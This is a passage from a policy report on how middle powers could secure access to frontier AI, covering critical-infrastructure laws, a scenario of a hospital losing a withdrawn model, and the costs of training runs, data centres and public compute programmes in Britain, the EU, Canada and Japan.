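Official advice reflects this. On 18 June 2026, with Fable and Mythos still offline, NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) told network defenders that effective security controls remained their best protection against newly discovered flaws. In Britain, WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reports AISI's finding that frontier capability was doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. In that announcement, the government advised businesses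 to take the same steps as against any other attack.

Much useful defensive AI is also well behind the frontier. IBM found in 2024 that organisations making heavy use of security AI and automation saved an average of more than two million dollars per breach. These organisations probably have better security in other ways too, so the tools probably don't account for all the savings, but any savings they did produce came before today's frontier models existed. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists system hardening and better threat detection among the uses of advanced AI. Within hardening, the best model seems to matter most for finding unknown flaws. Cheaper tools can sort alerts and check for missing updates.

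This evidence is limited because it describes past attacks, mostly by people using models that could not finish the NCSC's simulation. Woodward and Rogoyski call the dependence on frontier access "prospective rather than immediate", which seems right, although the July results suggest it may become immediate soon. They also suspect that the bottleneck is now repair, because AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, a government with a limited budget would protect its hospitals more by paying for staff to install updates than by securing another licence for a model that finds flaws.

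That could change through policy as well as technical progress. The NCSC has published a plan called Cyber Shield, in which "red" AI agents look for weaknesses and "blue" agents contain attacks in real time. The plan refers to "sovereign AI protections" at national level, according to FutureScot. If Britain built the blue agents on an American closed model and let them replace slower defences, that model would meet every test for criticality. It could also be withdrawn by a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

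### What the laws cover

None of the regimes in the table below names frontier AI as a sector. They differ mostly in how many duties they impose on data centres and cloud services, and in how much power they give a minister in an emergency.

| Regime | Coverage relevant to AI | Duties on operators | Emergency powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK designation, 2024 | Data infrastructure | None by itself | None by itself | In effect |
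| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Data centres, IT service companies and critical suppliers, added to existing rules for health, energy, water, transport and cloud | Manage risks, report serious incidents within 24 hours and in full within 72 | Minister may order specific action against a national security threat | Main duties not yet in force |
| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, 2018 | 11 sectors, including data storage and processing | Register assets, report incidents, maintain a risk programme | Directions to operators, and intervention by the signals intelligence agency as a last resort | In force, widened in 2024 |
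| EU NIS2 directive | 18 sectors, including cloud and data centres | Manage cyber risks, report incidents | Inspections, binding instructions and fines by national regulators | In force, late in several states |
| EU Critical Entities Resilience directive | 11 sectors, but no duties for digital infrastructure | Assess risks, take resilience measures, report incidents | Inspections and orders to fix breaches | In force, late in several states |
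| US list of critical sectors | 16 sectors, including information technology | Mostly voluntary, with binding rules in some sectors | Under separate laws for each sector | In effect |

Britain's treatment of data centres shows that designation can do little without duties attached. The government designated them critical national infrastructure in September 2024, giving them the same status as water, energy and the emergency services. By its own account, there were still no minimum requirements for their cyber security or resilience in March 2026. Orvanta Open College's *What is national infrastructure?* explains that the designation applies to the sub-sector as a whole, and that an individual site must still meet a criticality threshold.

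The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would fill the gap. It covers data centres with at least one megawatt of IT load, or ten if the owner runs the site only for itself, and makes the communications regulator Ofcom responsible for them. A hospital agency that ran a large open-weight model as its own fallback would need about thirteen H100s, which draw perhaps 20 kilowatts with their servers, far below either threshold. The agency would still have to protect those machines as a health operator, because the existing regulations cover the systems that an essential service relies on. The government's examples of such systems for a hospital include staff scheduling software, so a model that schedules staff is already in scope even though AI has not been designated.

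Ministers could also use secondary legislation to add new sectors, including AI services, without another Act. Parliament has been less keen to address foreign dependence directly. On 16 June 2026, four days after the American order, MPs voted 255 to 77 against making the government publish a digital sovereignty strategy, as recorded in Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. A narrower amendment on AI, dated 19 October, should help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a trade site, expected the bill to become law in late 2026 but to have practical effect only around 2028, because most of the duties need further regulations.

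Australia gives its ministers more direct power. Operators must report a cyber incident with a significant impact within 12 hours. In a serious emergency, the minister can authorise an order telling a company what to do. If that would not work against a cyber attack, the minister can have the Australian Signals Directorate act directly on the company's systems, provided the prime minister and the defence minister agree. Since the 2024 amendments, the minister can also authorise orders to companies in emergencies other than cyber attacks, which might well include the withdrawal of a model. But the Act protects only assets in Australia.

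The EU regulates critical infrastructure through two directives. NIS2 (European Union, 2022), which sets cyber security rules, applies to cloud and data-centre companies and requires foreign cloud providers that sell into the EU to appoint a representative there. Its definition of cloud computing is broad enough that a model served over a network arguably qualifies. The model's provider would then have to manage security risks and report incidents, but neither duty would entitle a customer to continued service if the United States ordered the provider to stop.

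The Critical Entities Resilience directive covers physical and general resilience. A company qualifies as a critical entity only if it operates in the member state and has its critical infrastructure there, which excludes a developer serving Europe from Virginia. But the EU also requires each government to assess how far its essential sectors depend on companies outside the EU. A government could use that assessment to find out which hospitals and grid operators rely on a single American model, without waiting for a new law.

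Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities under the CER directive, and an entity's duties begin ten months after its government notifies it. Some states had not passed the necessary law. In May the Commission took seven of them to court, according to Forrester's *Brussels Takes Seven Member States To Court Over CER*, and in July it took four states to court over NIS2, as The Record reports. France, Spain and the Netherlands were in both groups. In January the Commission had proposed amendments to make NIS2 clearer, CDE Almería notes.

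The American list has a different significance because the United States is the only allied country whose law binds most frontier developers. A presidential memorandum of April 2024 kept the list at 16 sectors. Designation mainly gives a sector a federal agency to work with. Compulsory powers come from other statutes, such as one that lets the energy secretary give orders to grid operators after the president declares a grid security emergency. If Washington listed frontier AI, it could gain stronger grounds to keep the models running for Americans first, which might leave allies worse off.

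Singapore's parliament passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill in October 2026 that will require about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres to hold licences, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). The regulator can fine a company up to a million Singapore dollars or 10% of its turnover in the country, and can act against operators that do not keep their economic promises. A licence gives the state continuing authority over the data centre, but not over a model whose weights are stored elsewhere.

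### One designation through an outage

Suppose the British bill is fully in force, and an NHS trust uses an American closed model to schedule its operating theatres. The developer then switches the model off after receiving an order from the US government.

The trust finds it has no schedule for Monday. It must notify its regulator within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72, copying both to the NCSC. The regulations cover equipment failure and human error as well as hacking, so a supplier's withdrawal that disrupted surgery would probably count as an incident. The data centre that hosts the patient records has nothing to report because its machines are working normally.

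By Saturday the health secretary wants to know what the government can order. According to the UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities*, it can issue an order only if a security or operational compromise of a relevant system, or the threat of one, creates a risk to national security, and the order is necessary and proportionate. A backlog at one trust is unlikely to meet that standard. Losing the same model across the whole health service might, if "operational compromise" includes a lawful withdrawal. But the power is mainly meant for dealing with hostile actors inside a network, so a court could read it more narrowly.

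If the conditions are met, the minister can tell a regulated organisation to take specific steps by a deadline, or not to do something. The trust might have to bring back manual scheduling or move to a second model. A data-centre company might have to keep machines available for the trust. A company that refuses can be fined up to 10% of turnover or £17 million, whichever is higher, plus up to £100,000 a day while the breach continues. For an NHS trust, the limit on the main fine would probably be £17 million.

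None of this applies to the developer unless it is also a regulated entity. A regulator could try to make it one in advance by designating it a critical supplier, a status the bill created with companies like the pathology laboratory in mind. The developer would then face a British fine for staying offline and American criminal penalties for restoring service. It would almost certainly obey the US government, because its staff and machines are in the United States. The British fine would come months later, too late to help the trust, which needs a schedule by Monday.

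CIPedia's *Critical Infrastructure* quotes a definition from the Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, that limits critical infrastructure to systems and assets "under the jurisdiction of a State". Designating frontier AI as critical infrastructure would have the same limit in practice. A British minister has authority over a data centre in Slough, the people who run it and any model weights they are free to use, but not over an American developer's decision about a server in Virginia.

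Designation would have been more useful before the Friday. Operators of essential services must take proportionate measures to limit the impact of incidents and keep the service going. A regulator could interpret this as barring hospitals from scheduling surgery with a closed model unless they have tested a replacement and kept staff who can do the scheduling. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that existing continuity plans missed the risk of a legally required withdrawal because the planners assumed the provider would be trying to restore the service. An annual rehearsal with the model switched off would expose this gap cheaply.

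### Objections to designation

The cost to business looks modest so far. The British government estimates that its whole bill would cost less than £150 million a year, and that cyber attacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion. The law would therefore pay for itself if it prevented about 1% of the losses. This comparison is rough because the losses fall on the whole economy and the bill regulates only part of it. The estimate also doesn't show what a hospital would spend to keep a second model and the staff to run it, which for AI could be the larger cost.

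A more serious worry is that designation protects companies that are already large. The EU's tests include market share, so the biggest provider is the most likely to qualify, and a large company can absorb an audit more easily than a start-up can. Customers may also take the label as an official endorsement. If a government declared one American model critical, that country's hospitals would have even less reason to try another. Size thresholds help small data centres, but they don't stop customers from reading the label as an endorsement. Designating the function rather than the provider avoids most of the problem, because a hospital trust that must keep its operating theatres running with or without a given model has a reason to consider alternatives.

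Secrecy is harder to reduce. Only officials with security clearance can see the British map of critical systems, and ministers may withhold a direction from Parliament on grounds of national security or commercial harm. If half the health service relied on one model, outsiders couldn't check whether officials had noticed. The government can fairly reply that a public map of the country's weakest points would help attackers. It could still publish how many essential operators have a tested substitute for their main AI supplier, without naming them. Companies can ask a court to review a direction, but that does little for patients or the press.

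Some also fear that designation would give the state control over a general-purpose technology. The same model may schedule surgery, write advertisements and help with homework, and if "AI" as a whole were designated, all three uses could be subject to emergency orders. The tests of necessity and proportionality offer some protection, but a narrow definition would offer more, because ministers will be able to widen the regime without a new Act.

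Governments may also use critical infrastructure designation to narrow what operators can buy. In August 2026 the British government raised the possibility of banning essential services from buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). The proposal was about cyber security in general, but if officials applied it to Chinese models, a hospital could lose the open-weight model it kept as a fallback in case an American model became unavailable.

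## What it costs to train and run frontier models

A government could consider training its own model if it can't give orders to an American developer and may soon bar its hospitals from using Chinese models. One training run on 100,000 current chips costs about half a billion dollars if the government already owns the machines, which cost more than eight billion dollars to buy.

### The arithmetic of a training run

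The total computation in a run is the product of four numbers:

total operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time

Take 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, the most common choice for very large sites in 2026. The figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), an estimate of what SpaceX has built in Tennessee, work out at about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip, using the low-precision 8-bit numbers that suit much of AI work. No cluster keeps up that speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and some of them break. Developers rarely publish the share they achieve, so suppose it is 30%. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, which gives:

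100,000 × (5 × 10<sup>15</sup>) × 0.3 × (8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations

That is thirteen times the threshold in the California law and about two and a half times the size of xAI's Grok 4 training run, the largest for which Epoch AI has a figure. The newest models may have used more.

Colossus 2 opened with 110,000 of these chips, cost $9.1 billion and drew 239 megawatts. At the same ratios, 100,000 chips would cost about $8.3 billion and draw 217 megawatts. For a typical American site, Epoch AI adds 14% to the power draw for cooling and other losses, and prices electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. On those assumptions, electricity for 100,000 chips running at full load for a hundred days would cost about $50 million.

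Capital costs far more. Epoch AI puts the annual capital cost of servers at 24% of their purchase price and that of buildings at 13%, which covers both depreciation and investors' expected return. If servers and networking make up about two-thirds of the $8.3 billion, capital costs for a hundred days are about $470 million. That brings the cost of the run to roughly $520 million, nine-tenths of which is capital. These figures depend heavily on how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI's total for a one-gigawatt site is $8.5 billion a year, but it would be $13 billion if the equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

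Renting the hardware instead of buying it would still be expensive. Winter-Levy and two co-authors estimate that a large cloud company can charge about $10 an hour for a GB200. At that price the same run would cost $2.4 billion, though a customer of this size would surely negotiate a discount.

The final run is also a small part of the cost of a new model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. If that ratio held for the hundred-day run, the other research would occupy the same cluster for another 900 days. A follower can skip many of the failed experiments by copying what worked, so its total should be lower. It is hard to say how much lower, since the ratio comes from one company in one year.

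### Why estimates per gigawatt disagree

Analysts usually price large data centers per gigawatt of power. The broker Bernstein has published at least three such estimates in about a year. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports the earliest and compares it with Nvidia's own figure. *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* (卜, June 2026) reports a much higher one, and 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026) reports the October revision. Epoch AI gives its figures in its catalogue of large sites and in *The finances of AI*.

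| Who | When | Chips | Cost per gigawatt | Power counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2025 | Probably future ones | $50–60 billion | Not stated |
| Bernstein | November 2025 | GB200 | $35 billion | Probably the whole site |
| Epoch AI, catalogue | Around the end of 2025 | Various | $44 billion | Servers only |
| Epoch AI, cost model | May 2026 | GB200 | $38 billion | Servers only |
| Bernstein | June 2026 | Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation | $47 billion | The whole site |
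| Bernstein | October 2026 | Several, with Vera Rubin the dearest | $34.6–39.5 billion | Probably the whole site |

Epoch AI's $38 billion is the cost per gigawatt of server power, so it can't be compared directly with the top of Bernstein's October range, $39.5 billion per gigawatt of site power. Bernstein's June estimate assumed that server racks take 78% of a site's power. If that share still holds, the October figure is about $51 billion per gigawatt of servers. A Vera Rubin site would then cost about a third more than a GB200 site with the same server power, and Nvidia's figure no longer looks inflated. The newer site is still the better buy because, by Bernstein's count, each rack does 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic.

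Bernstein changed its estimate mostly because of memory. In June it priced a Rubin chip at about $55,000 and a full rack of 72 at $9.1 million, because it expected the fast memory beside each chip to roughly triple in price by 2027. In October it revised its assumptions about memory and storage and cut the rack estimate to $7.52 million. The cost of chips arriving in 2028 therefore depends partly on the memory market, and a finance ministry budgeting for them now should probably allow $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt of servers.

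### The frontier gets dearer while old abilities get cheaper

In 2024, Epoch AI found that the cost of training a frontier model had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. The newest figure, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, is 3.5 a year. Training computation grows faster, by a factor of five a year, because a dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in computation since 2018 to longer training runs. Runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer that trains for too long ends up with an outdated model.

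*The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, shows slower growth in training costs. The most expensive known run in July 2026 had cost about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, which is only a doubling each year. But the chart can include only runs whose cost someone has estimated, and developers now disclose little. Company accounts fit the faster rate better. Anthropic's spending on compute has roughly quadrupled each year and OpenAI's has tripled, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Those totals include inference, so they don't show how fast training costs alone have grown.

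The computing capacity of the largest single site has grown at a similar pace, doubling every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. The 100,000-chip cluster in the example has the computing capacity of about 250,000 H100s. It would have been the world's largest in the spring of 2025 but is now about a sixth the size of Colossus 2.

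Meanwhile, any given level of ability is getting cheaper. Between April 2023 and March 2025, the price of producing text at a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold, according to Epoch AI. It also found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier of about a year earlier. This is partly because chips have improved, and partly because developers find more efficient designs and train small models on the output of large ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

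Suppose the leading developer's newest training run costs $1 billion, and the computation used in leading runs grows fivefold each year. Repeating last year's leading run on today's chips would take a fifth of the computation and cost $200 million. Repeating the run from two years ago would cost $40 million. Better methods would reduce both figures. Many middle powers could afford either run.

A state would struggle to stay one year behind the leader because it would have to raise its spending as fast as the leader does, from $200 million to $8.6 billion after three years. If it kept its budget flat, its computation would grow 49% a year while the leader's grew 400%, and it would fall about nine months further behind every year. The gap in ability may well be smaller than this gap in computation, because followers learn from published work. Still, Woodward and Rogoyski seem right that almost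 no state can train models at the leaders' pace.

Falling prices help more with some tasks than others. A model that drafts good hospital letters in 2026 will draft them just as well in 2028, at a fraction of the cost. A cyber agency benefits less, because its opponents will be using newer models.

### Carnegie's model of where data centres get built

Governments that can't afford these sites often try to attract companies that can, usually with cheap electricity or tax relief. In June 2026 Winter-Levy and co-authors published a financial model for the Carnegie Endowment which suggests that most of this effort is misdirected.

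They imagine a hyperscaler building the same 100-megawatt AI data centre, filled with GB200 chips, in each of ten countries. For each country they estimate construction and equipment costs, electricity, staff, taxes and the time until the first chips run. They then project twelve years of income and costs, assuming that chips earn $10 an hour at first and less as they age, that customers use 70% of the capacity, and that the owner replaces the chips every four years. They add a resale value at the end and discount future money at about 6% a year after inflation. They value the American site at roughly $10 billion. The table shows how much various changes would reduce that value.

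| Change to the American site | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at double the price | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, with 60% of it passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| Loss of the immediate tax write-off for equipment | $61 million |
| A hot climate instead of Finland's | $60 million |

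A one-year delay costs about 25% more than doubling the price of electricity would. Electricity prices matter less than ministers tend to think because electricity costs less than 5% of the site's yearly revenue, while chips account for most of the investment and cost about the same everywhere.

The delay penalty is the size it is because, in the model, a late site mostly postpones its income instead of losing it. Pushing $10 billion back by a year at a 6% discount rate costs about $570 million, close to the published result. Losing a year's income outright would cost well over $2 billion, since the site earns nearly $200 million a month once it is full. The finding therefore depends largely on the discount rate and on the assumption that later chips will earn as much as today's. If AI prices collapsed in two years, a late site would lose far more.

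Speed also determines most of the ranking. The paper estimates the time from approval to first operation at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The Emirates rank first and Germany last, but these positions are fragile. A one-year delay would drop the United States from second to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The baseline ignores the war with Iran, in which two Amazon data centres in the Emirates were struck in March 2026, and a long war would drop the Emirates to sixth. The paper reports only low to moderate confidence in its timelines outside the United States. For instance, its Indian estimate for grid-powered sites relies on two projects by one company.

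The model leaves out several things that a government would care about. It counts time only from a project's approval, so it misses early land and planning work, which can take years. It treats revenue as equal in every country, although the paper reports that cloud prices in South Korea were 23% higher. It also omits American export licences. More importantly, it measures the return to the company that owns the site. A state that wants computers it can use during a dispute gets no benefit from a data centre whose owner must obey Washington, even if the site is quick to build and profitable. The paper's advice against subsidies is persuasive for commercial sites, which can pay for themselves, but it doesn't settle whether a state should pay for capacity of its own.

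### Public budgets, private budgets and the grid

In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. By October, Fortune had reported plans by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone that totaled as much as $740 billion. At that rate, the four companies spend the price of the 100,000-chip cluster in about four days. In about three weeks, they would spend enough to build the European Union's planned sites, which would number up to five and each be roughly the size of that cluster.

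The comparison slightly overstates the gap, since the private figure includes leases, power contracts and upkeep, and much of the capacity serves customers outside the United States. Private spending may also not keep rising. In June, Epoch AI projected that investment by the five largest spenders would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, making them more dependent on borrowing. But a later Epoch AI case study of Anthropic concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit.

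Electricity is more often the immediate limit. In the United States, new power sources waited an average of five years for a grid connection in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. In Britain, some power suppliers have waited ten years or more to connect, and data centres outside Scotland can wait five years or more. Large transformers take over two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. Many companies avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site, as SpaceX did with turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. But GE Vernova, one of the main makers of large turbines, has sold out through 2028, and on-site power usually costs more than grid power.

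Connection rules cause some of the delay. Texas connects new generators in two to three years, compared with five to seven in most of the country, because it lets them start before the surrounding lines are upgraded and cuts their output when those lines are overloaded. Industry insiders interviewed for the Carnegie paper said that developers drop two-thirds of data centres' requests for power once they have to pay to stay in the queue. Adopting Texas's approach and charging for places in the queue would cost governments very little.

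A government with enough money to buy AI chips would still have to wait behind larger customers. The hyperscalers order far more from Taiwan's packaging plants than any middle power could. Memory is also in short supply, and it now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components. A state that orders once every few years is a minor customer for both packaging and memory suppliers.

The shortage of skilled people is also uneven. Running a finished data center takes few of them. Bernstein counts eight to ten employees at even the largest, which seems too low if it includes security and repairs. Building one takes electrical engineers and construction managers, who are also in demand on other large projects. Training a frontier model takes researchers who have done it before, and most of them work for the companies a state would be trying to catch up with.

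### Why running a model is a different problem

During training, thousands of chips exchange results constantly, so they need very fast links and are easiest to run on a single site. No user is waiting for an answer, so the site can be far from cities, wherever power is available. The operator can also save progress and pause training when the grid is short of power. The International Energy Agency estimates that if data centres could cut their demand 1% of the time, American and European grids would have room for about 110 gigawatts of additional data centres.

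Inference is easy to split across sites because each copy of a model answers requests independently. The hospital agency's copy of an open-weight model needs only about thirteen H100s, and more users can be served by adding copies in several modest buildings. A hospital service should use more than one site, because it needs a backup when the first fails and can't stop for an hour to relieve the grid. Demand also follows the working day, so the owner pays for chips that sit idle at night unless someone finds other work for them.

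Most current uses of frontier models do not require nearby data centres, because a request spends far less time travelling than the model takes to answer it. A hospital in Oslo could use machines in Portugal without noticing the delay. Robots, vehicles and live translation may need closer machines. Today, privacy law and the risk that a foreign government will give orders to the operator are stronger reasons than speed to keep inference in the home country.

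A country would need only a small share of the world's memory supply to run a million frontier-model agents at once. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million of these agents simultaneously, or billions of agents using efficient open models. A million frontier agents would therefore need roughly 0.6% to 3% of that memory, while a million agents using efficient open models would need less than 0.1%.

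## Public investment in national compute

A middle power can't match frontier training budgets, but it can afford enough chips to run good models and supply its researchers. Britain plans to spend up to £2 billion on public computing by 2030, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Whether this spending protects against a cut-off depends mostly on who owns the chips and who decides what runs on them. A government largely settles both when it chooses how to pay.

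### Five ways to pay

| Instrument | Who owns the chips | Who chooses the users | What the state can do in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned supercomputer | The state or a public university | A public research body | Clear the queue, if its agreement with the operator allows |
| Grant to a private builder | The company | The company, within the terms of the grant | Use whatever capacity the grant reserved |
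| Advance purchase of capacity | The supplier | The state, for the hours it bought | Use those hours, unless another government orders the supplier to stop |
| Equity stake | The company | The company's managers | Vote as a shareholder |
| Planning or grid priority | The company | The company | Very little, unless the permission came with conditions |

When the state owns a machine, a ministry pays the whole cost, a university or national centre houses and runs it, and researchers apply for GPU hours (one GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip). The state also bears the whole risk of the chips becoming outdated. If the state instead gives a company a grant towards a machine, the same public money can fund more computing capacity because the company raises the rest. But the company has to earn a return, so it will sell time to the highest bidder unless the grant agreement forbids it.

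Advance purchase can mean buying hours in a data centre before it opens, which gives the builder a customer to show its bank. It can also mean buying chips that don't exist yet. Britain is doing this under an "advance market commitment", a promise to buy a new product once the supplier can deliver it. Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (2026) names the suppliers as Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, three British companies with unusual chip designs. Their equipment will go into the national research machines. The public sector will own this hardware, but it may arrive late or perform worse than expected.

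An equity stake gives the state a share of any profit and some influence over where the company grows. It's a poor tool for emergencies, because a minority shareholder can't redirect a company's chips at short notice.

Giving a company priority in planning and grid connections costs the treasury least and leaves the company in control, but it fails if the grid can't supply enough power. In September, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported on a power shortage at one British project. In October, Microsoft withdrew from a large British data-centre agreement after connection delays reportedly pushed the site's power supply into the 2030s, according to Modern Scot's *Microsoft Quits UK Data Centre Over Grid Delays* (2026).

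### Britain's research machines

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of publicly funded supercomputers that researchers and small companies can use for free. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, puts the cost of the first stage at £250 million, which paid for two machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100, so it has about 2% of the capacity of the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. Dawn in Cambridge had 1,024 Intel chips. AIRR opened in July 2025, and neither machine had grown by April 2026.

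In August 2026 Cambridge started up Zenith, a supercomputer that replaces Dawn, as Cambridge University Hospitals notes. The government put £36 million into the upgrade, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). The University of Cambridge's user manual, *Zenith quickstart*, describes 72 nodes with eight AMD chips each, but only 32 of the nodes belong to AIRR. Their 256 chips replace Dawn's 1,024, so AIRR has fewer chips than it had at its launch, although each new chip is much faster. The government has promised to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030.

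In an official evaluation summarised by Salmon, consultants at London Economics called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" and counted 414 projects from 43 universities. Users seem happy, and about two-fifths said that access had led to a new innovation, product or service. A companion report estimates a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending on AI compute, but this is necessarily speculative because the main machine has run for less than a year and a half.

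The machines are also filling up. The government's Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million fund for British AI start-ups, can offer them time on AIRR as well as money. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months for more than 67 million GPU hours, while Isambard-AI would supply 48 million if it ran nonstop for a year. The fund responded by doubling the start-ups' share. With so little new hardware, the extra hours must come mostly from time that universities could have used.

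Estimates of national demand are much less reliable. A second consulting firm, Technopolis, puts current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year and says that national facilities meet about 15% of Britain's advanced needs. These figures can't both describe the same demand, because Isambard-AI's annual output is about 0.1% of 33 billion hours. Supplying 33 billion hours would also take nearly four million H100s running all year, more than a fifth of the world's capacity, and it is hard to believe that Britain needs that much. The 15% comes from a survey that Technopolis admits probably over-represents existing users of the national machines.

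#### Who gets time, and whether a hospital could

The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* sets out three routes to GPU time. Small companies can get up to 20,000 GPU hours to develop a product before it goes on sale. First-time users and people testing code can get up to 10,000. They can now use these hours on Isambard-AI or Zenith, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Larger research projects could get between 50,000 and 150,000, but applications closed in January 2026.

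Start-ups that come through the Sovereign AI Unit can get up to a million GPU-hours each. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists the criteria as relevance to British capability, a plan to grow, technical quality and real need for the chips. A million GPU-hours is equivalent to using all of Isambard-AI for just under eight days. It is about one six-hundredth of the compute in the earlier example of a hundred-day training run, which would be enough to train a specialised model or run a series of experiments, but not to train a model close to the frontier.

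Suppose the hospital agency loses access to its closed model and asks AIRR for the thirteen chips needed to run an open-weight substitute. None of the three access routes fits, because all are for research and development, and the published rules contain no emergency procedure. Even if an official approved the request as a first-time user's test, 10,000 chip-hours would run thirteen chips for 32 days. As the main funder, the government could presumably persuade Bristol to provide the chips, but officials shouldn't have to negotiate that during an emergency. A clause in the operating agreement reserving 5% of Isambard-AI for emergencies would release about 270 chips, enough to run twenty copies of a very large model. Researchers could use those chips the rest of the time.

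#### Promises and working machines

Britain has yet to spend most of its £2 billion. Ministers expect to have put about £350 million into the Bristol and Cambridge sites by 2030. The next national supercomputer is being built in Edinburgh, after a long dispute between the present government and its predecessor over whether the money had ever been set aside. The building's frame was complete in September, according to *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026), published by EPCC, the national supercomputing centre. EPCC had still not chosen the machine that autumn, and it expects service to begin in early 2028, according to its newsletter (EPCC, 2026).

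Official announcements blur the difference between commitments and delivery. The Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) lists the purchase from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai under "six months of delivery", although ministers had announced those contracts only two days earlier. It also lists a £750 million commitment to a supercomputer that will use several kinds of chip. Public spending on AI has still risen recently. Stanford HAI counts $454 million of British public AI contracts of all kinds in 2024, more than a quarter of the total for the decade.

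The Sovereign AI Unit is also at an early stage. According to the UK government, its first equity investment went to Callosum, which develops AI infrastructure, and six other start-ups got free time on AIRR. In return, the unit took a right of first refusal on later investment in some of the six. That is a sensible arrangement, but it doesn't give the state any chips.

### The European Union, Canada, Japan and South Korea

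The EU has promised far more money than Britain. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI site, puts the EU's commitment to AI computing at more than €20 billion. The EU and its member states buy supercomputers together through a body called EuroHPC. They have added "AI factories", which give companies and research centres time on these machines and free technical help. The planned "gigafactories" would be much larger, and private companies would build them with public support.

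| Machine | AI chips | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter, Germany | 24,000 | Working |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | Working |
| Zenith, Britain | 576, of which 256 for AIRR | Working, after an early-access period that began in August |
| LUMI-AI, Finland | None installed yet | EuroHPC chose the supplier by September |
| Edinburgh national supercomputer | Not chosen | Building under construction |
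| EU gigafactories | More than 100,000 each, at up to five sites | Planned |

The three working machines have about 30,000 chips between them, while the gigafactories would have half a million. According to the article, the gigafactories will open by 2027, which looks very optimistic. At Carnegie's estimate of 42 months for Germany, a site approved today would open in mid-2030. France or Finland might be faster.

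A government can extend its role in the supply chain by owning a company that builds supercomputers. The contract for Lumi-AI, a supercomputer in Finland, is Bull's first major deal since the French government renationalised the company (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). Bull builds complete supercomputers but gets its AI chips from other companies.

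Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy of December 2024 offered up to C$2 billion: as much as C$1 billion for public supercomputers, C$700 million to help companies build data centres, and C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for computing time. The first large grant, of up to C$240 million, went to the Canadian developer Cohere, which planned to spend it on capacity in an Ontario data centre run by CoreWeave, an American cloud company. The grant may well help Cohere grow, but it does little to secure continued access to computing, because CoreWeave must obey US government orders even though the chips are in Canada.

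Japan subsidises domestic cloud companies, such as Sakura Internet, that buy American chips and rent them out. If the United States cut off American cloud services, these companies would still have their machines and could legally run them. The government would have to rely on the subsidy terms or emergency powers to get priority over paying customers.

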